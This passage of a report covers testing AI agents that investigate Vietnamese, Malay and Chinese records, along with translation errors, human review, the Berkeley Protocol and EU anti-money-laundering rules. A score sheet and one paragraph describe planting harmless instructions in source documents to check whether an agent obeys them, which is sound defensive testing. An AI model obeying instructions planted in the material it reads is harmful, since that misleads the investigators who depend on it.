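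A judge makes more sense if it is very accurate, or if the organisation plans to repeat the test many times.

### How many tasks to use

The most efficient comparison uses the same tasks in both languages. Each task needs a single result per language, for example a pass if all three runs succeeded. Three runs of a task don't count as three tasks, because they tend to fail for the same reasons. Here are invented results for 200 tasks:

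| | Passed in Vietnamese | Failed in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in English | 90 | 30 |
| Failed in English | 12 | 68 |

The agent passed 60% of tasks in English and 51% in Vietnamese. The gap comes entirely from the 42 tasks it passed in only one language, 30 in English and 12 in Vietnamese. If language made no difference, these tasks should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Caciolai and colleagues also used.

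To plan a test, let b be the share of tasks that the agent will pass only in English, and c the share that it will pass only in Vietnamese. The number of tasks needed is:

n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will show a gap about 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap of the expected size, at 80%. With b = 0.15 and c = 0.06, the gap is 9 points and n is about 200.

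With 50 tasks, the agent would pass seven or eight only in English and three only in Vietnamese. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 happens by chance about 23% of the time, so it wouldn't count as evidence of a gap. The chance of detecting a real 9-point gap is about 28% by the usual approximation and below 20% with an exact test, so the team would probably miss it. The team should report the range as well as the estimate, because a measured gap of 9 points is compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for Vietnamese to a 21-point disadvantage.

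If the tasks differed between languages, a team would need many more of them, about 480 in English and another 480 in Vietnamese at the same success rates.

A team needs fewer tasks to detect a larger gap. In OmnilingualGAIA2, Claude passed every run in English but not in the other language for 23% of the task and language combinations, and the reverse was true for 7%. At those rates, about 90 tasks would be enough. A team that doesn't know what to expect can run a pilot to estimate b and c, but because a small pilot gives only rough estimates, the team should plan for a smaller gap than the pilot shows.

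### A score sheet for each stage

The score sheet below measures each stage of the work separately, because a single success rate doesn't show where an agent goes wrong. The results are invented and cover one agent.

| Stage | Measure | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Evidence recall | 80% | 62% |
| Searching for names | Name-search recall: share of the known matches that appeared among the candidates | 95% | 78% |
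| Comparing records | False merges: share of different pairs that the agent judged the same | 3% | 4% |
| Comparing records | Missed matches: share of matching pairs that the agent judged different | 5% | 9% |
| Stating confidence | Calibration error | 6 points | 14 points |
| Completing the task | All-runs success | 60% | 51% |
| Resisting manipulation | Share of planted instructions that the agent ignored | 98% | 94% |

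This agent loses most at the two search stages, so better search terms and more name variants would probably help more than new instructions for comparing records. The organisation should also set a separate confidence threshold for Vietnamese.

The team can measure the comparison stage separately by giving the agent pairs of records, so that search failures don't affect the result. The pairs that describe different people should include some with identical or very similar names, since almost any agent can tell apart two names that look nothing alike. The team also needs to break down name-search recall by type of variation, such as missing tone marks or a changed word order. Huyut's average was about 95% even though the result for one kind of name was much weaker.

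To test how an agent handles instructions planted in its sources, the team should add harmless ones to the documents, some in English and some in the local language, and check the tool log to see whether the agent carried them out. A perfect score on a small test doesn't prove the agent is safe, because an agent that ignores all 50 instructions in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 6%.

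The results apply only to the exact model, search tool and instructions that the team tested. If any of these changes, the team should run the test again, with some new tasks in case anyone has used the old ones to improve the agent.

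## Choosing between translation, the original text and human review

An investigator with a folder of Vietnamese filings can have software translate them into English before the agent sees them, let the agent read the originals, or do both and compare the results. The choice affects which mistakes the agent makes and whether an English-speaking reviewer could notice them.

### Translating first or reading the original

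When Lu and colleagues supplied the documents to agents, the agents scored 5 to 13 points lower if the documents weren't in English. Translation could recover roughly that much at most, and a real translation also adds errors.

Translation could help much more with search, which was the larger problem. An organisation that holds the documents can translate them all and add the translations to its search index, so that English queries can match English text. It can't do this with a government registry or the live web.

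Direct comparisons of working from a translation and working from the original text mostly use small models and short questions, and their results conflict. *SoT* (2025), which proposes a way of prompting models to reason in several languages, reports worse results when translation replaced the first step of its method. Translation errors carried over into the later steps, whether the model or an outside system such as Baidu's did the translating.

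*No One Fits All* (2026) reviews studies in which reasoning in English often worked better than reasoning in the original language. But translation tends to fail on questions that depend on local culture, and with models whose training is less focused on English. The paper describes a system trained to choose a method for each question. The best choice depended on the quality of the translation, the amount of training text in the language, and features of the model's answers.

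Results also vary with the model. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) tested prompts with different parts translated into Hindi or French. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo did worse whenever any part was not in English, but the BLOOMZ models, which were built for many languages, improved in most arrangements.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a leading agent of 2026 does better with Malay or Vietnamese records in translation or in the original. An organisation can try both methods on a few of its own closed cases. Until it has, letting a strong agent read the original is a reasonable default.

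If an agent does translate a source, it should state what the translation is for. When GPT-5.2 translated news between Spanish and Chinese, the language of the instructions hardly mattered: average quality scores were 8.33 for English and Spanish prompts and 8.20 for Chinese ones. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that describing the translation's purpose matters substantially more. For an investigation, the agent could specify that the text is evidence about who bought what, that names must also appear in their original script, and that the translator should flag any word with two plausible meanings.

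### Errors in names, numbers and legal terms

Models often get names wrong when they translate. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) had 13 models each translate 50 English questions into Korean. Native speakers found errors in 459 of the 650 translations, including wrong names in 266. The questions came from a competition on translating names, and the models are now old, so the rate should be lower for ordinary contracts and current models.

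Hiring a translator doesn't remove the risk of errors in names. *REBEAL* (2026) analysed errors that annotators had marked in human and machine translations. In translations from Hebrew into English, names accounted for 14.7% of the human errors and 16.5% of the machine errors. Annotators rated 38% of the Hebrew name errors as major, but only one of several thousand style errors in a set of German translations. How well a translation reads is therefore not enough to establish that it is safe to use, because a fluent translation can still name the wrong company.

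Translation systems also alter text that they should copy unchanged, such as email addresses and alphanumeric codes. Of the systems tested in *Do Not Change Me* (2025), Google Translate was the most likely to get a single character wrong. One wrong character in a registration number could point to another company. Ordinary software can prevent this by extracting every number from the original and checking it against the translation.

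Software can't do this as easily for amounts, because languages write large numbers differently. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so 3500万元 is 35 million yuan. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested open models on Chinese and English business data in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mistranslated up to 20% of the numbers with large units. Vietnamese uses a full stop to separate thousands, so an order for "1.500" chips is for fifteen hundred.

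There seem to be no comparable recent figures for negation or legal terms in these languages, but examples show the risks. Vietnamese *chưa* and Malay *belum* mean "not yet", and a translation that drops the word makes a planned delivery look completed. A Chinese company's 法定代表人 is the person with authority to act for the company, but the usual translation, "legal representative", may make an English reader think of a lawyer. In a Vietnamese criminal case, *khởi tố* opens proceedings against a suspect and *truy tố* sends the suspect to trial. English reports often translate both as "prosecuted", which a hurried reader may take to mean "convicted".

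### Matching the method to the document

| Documents | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large collection that the agent searches for leads | Translate for searching and keep the originals alongside | English queries find little in text in other languages, especially Chinese |
| Registry extracts, customs forms, shareholder lists | Read the original | They consist mostly of names and numbers, which translation can damage |
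| News and background | Either | A small error is unlikely to decide the case |
| Contracts, licences and court rulings that support an accusation | Do both, then ask a fluent reader | One word can reverse the finding |

An investigation can use both the original text and a translation by having a separate process read each one. Both processes fill in the same fields, such as the buyer, the quantity and the date, without access to each other's answers. Software then compares the fields and sends any disagreement to a person who reads the original language.

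Comparing the two processes is less useful if they make the same mistakes. In an invented example, each extracts the same 1,000 facts, and the first gets 50 wrong and the second 80. If the errors are independent, about 4 facts will be wrong in both versions, and the comparison will flag about 122 others. If half of the first process's 50 errors also appear in the second, the comparison will flag only 80 facts, and up to 25 errors will pass unnoticed. It's therefore better to translate with a different model from the one that reads the original, and to check a sample of the answers that agree.

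### Reviewers who don't read the language

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and chose which of two photographs matched each message. One faulty translation turned *pisé letras* ("I stepped on letters") into "write letters", which matched the photograph of a wall of handwritten notes instead of the one of a floor with letters on it.

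Visitors who spoke no Spanish didn't notice the translation faults, not even odd English wording that other English speakers had spotted in a separate check. Those who spoke some Spanish noticed odd wording but not changes in meaning, and only highly proficient speakers noticed both. When a faulty translation pointed to the wrong photograph, the first two groups chose wrongly more often but were no less confident.

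The museum task was casual, and only 63 of the visitors spoke no Spanish. That left about 21 people for each of the three kinds of error, too few to estimate how many errors reviewers who don't speak the source language would catch. The result for partial speakers is more reliable because it comes from 353 people. It suggests that a colleague who once took a course in Vietnamese cannot replace a fluent reader.

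Some kinds of help make people better at judging whether a translation is safe to share. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to make that judgment about Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Half of the 20 translations were faulty. Participants decided first without help, then with one of four kinds of help. The table shows their second decisions.

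| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the text, answered from the original and from the translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Translation turned back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| An AI model's explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and even with the best help, participants got almost a quarter of the decisions wrong. They were also generally better at recognising good translations than faulty ones, although catching faulty ones matters more in a safety check.

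These participants could read the original but not the translation. An English-speaking investigator has the opposite problem, and as Ki and colleagues point out, translating the English back into the source language wouldn't help someone who can't read that language. The questions could still help if the investigator put each one, such as "Who received the servers?", to two processes, one given only the Vietnamese original and the other only the English translation, and then compared their English answers. Nobody has tested this version, and it can still miss an error that both processes make.

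### What the reviewer should see

A fluent reviewer can work quickly if the agent includes the evidence for each finding. In this invented example, the agent reports that a man on a watchlist received servers.

| Item | Example | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | *Công ty chưa bàn giao 12 máy chủ cho ông Lê Minh Dũng.* | The company has "not yet" handed over the servers |
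| Translation | "The company handed over 12 servers to Mr Le Minh Dung." | The translation dropped *chưa* |
| Name in its own script | Lê Minh Dũng | Whether the watchlist has Dũng or Dung |
| Source address and saved copy | The filing's web page, with date and page number | Whether the filing is genuine and what the surrounding text adds |
| Agent's reason | "Le Minh Dung is on the watchlist and received the servers." | Whether the conclusion follows |

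The reviewer should read the original passage and reach a view before seeing the agent's reason. In the Spanish test, AI explanations led people to abandon a correct decision almost twice as often as questions or back-translation did. The agent's reason is similar to those explanations, so it may have the same effect.

Staff who don't read Vietnamese can still compare names and numbers character by character, confirm who runs the website, and check that the conclusion follows from the translated passage. They shouldn't approve a finding that depends on the wording of the original.

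### Links that no reviewer sees

To report a true link between a company and a restricted shipment, an agent has to find the document, identify the name, match the records and keep the link in its report. If these stages are independent, multiplying their success rates gives the share of true links that reach the report.

| Stage | English: success rate | English: links left | Other language: success rate | Other language: links left |
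|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the document | 0.95 | 95 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Searching for the name | 0.99 | 94 | 0.85 | 68 |
| Comparing the records | 0.98 | 92 | 0.95 | 65 |
| Keeping the link in the report | 0.98 | 90 | 0.95 | 61 |

The rates are invented, and none looks alarming by itself. More than 61 links would survive if the same obscure companies caused the failures at every stage, and 80 would survive if the overlap were complete.

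Suppose the agent's report in the other language also contains 15 false links. A perfect reviewer removes all 15, and the share of correct links rises from 80% to 100%. But the report still has only 61 of the 100 true links, because the reviewer never saw the other 39. About 20 were in documents the agent didn't find, 12 involved names its search missed, and 7 were links it rejected or left out.

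Making the last two stages perfect would raise the total from 61 to 68, while bringing the first two up to the English rates would raise it to 85. Huyut's sanctions study, which involved Turkish spellings of Arabic names, also suggested that improving the first two stages would help more.

Reviewers need to look at what the agent searched and discarded as well as what it reported. They should start with searches that returned nothing, then look at candidates the agent rejected and documents it opened but didn't cite. A random sample is inefficient when missed links are rare. If 3 of 2,000 rejected candidates are true links, a random sample of 200 has only about a 27% chance of including one or more of them. It makes sense to spend most of the review time on near misses, such as names that differ by one tone mark, and a little on a random sample.

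Neither sample can include documents the agent never found, so a fluent speaker should also search independently for part of the case. Suppose the speaker finds 40 true links, and 24 of them are already in the agent's report. The agent has then found an estimated 60% of the links, give or take 15 points, and the speaker has added 16 new ones. The estimate will be too high if both tend to find the same easy links.

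### The Berkeley Protocol

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a guide to using online evidence in cases about human rights violations and international crimes. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released an advance version in 2020, and the United Nations published the final edition in 2022. The protocol isn't law and says little about AI, but several of its rules apply directly to an agent that reads foreign records.

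- **Searching:** Investigators should ideally use keywords in all relevant languages and scripts, and should record the search terms and search engines that led them to relevant material.
- **Saving:** For evidence in court, the minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Good practice adds a hash value, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.
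- **Translating:** Translation counts as processing. Investigators should work on a copy, leave the original untouched and document what they did.
- **Explaining:** The users or developers of automated software must be able to explain it in court.
- **Reporting:** Reports should include evidence that favours the accused, describe the method and identify gaps. Public reports should ideally also appear in the languages of the affected communities, which gives the people they name a chance to spot a mistranslation.

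The Berkeley Protocol doesn't require investigators to record every search result, because that would be a heavy burden and prove little. The burden is small for an agent, since software can log its searches automatically. But the Protocol also limits investigators to collecting only the data they need. A sensible compromise is to log the addresses of rejected pages without saving full copies of pages about people unconnected to the case.

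Replicability is a harder problem. Torres Sepulveda, who works at the same Berkeley centre, and Yolum argue in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs* (2025) that generative AI is too unpredictable for work that must be repeatable and traceable, and that investigators are safer using it only for experiments. Their objection is weaker when the agent only supplies a lead, because another investigator can read the saved contract without repeating the agent's run. It remains strong when the agent reports that it found nothing, because there is no document to check.

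### The EU rule from July 2027

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, covers banks and other businesses that must check their customers, but not journalists or research groups as such. It applies from July 10, 2027, except to football agents and professional clubs, which have until 2029.

Article 76(5) lets these businesses make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, on three conditions:

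- The system may use only data that the business obtained under the regulation's customer-checking rules.
- Certain decisions must be subject to "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
- The customer may get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

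The second condition covers acceptances as well as refusals, so it can apply when an agent wrongly clears someone. The article doesn't define "meaningful" or mention language skills, but a reviewer who can't read Vietnamese has no good way to check that a refusal based on a Vietnamese court ruling is accurate. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to an automated process doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes, and that oversight has to be carefully structured.

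The third condition affects how a bank uses the agent's written reasons. The regulation forbids telling a customer about a report of suspicious activity, so a bank can't simply forward the agent's reasoning to the customer as its explanation.

When a business processes personal data about criminal offences, its procedures must also distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A translation that uses "prosecuted" for both *khởi tố* and *truy tố* makes these stages hard to distinguish. The business must also keep, generally for five years, a record of how it assessed a suspicious transaction, even if it decided not to report it. Reviewers can search those records for cases that the agent wrongly dismissed.
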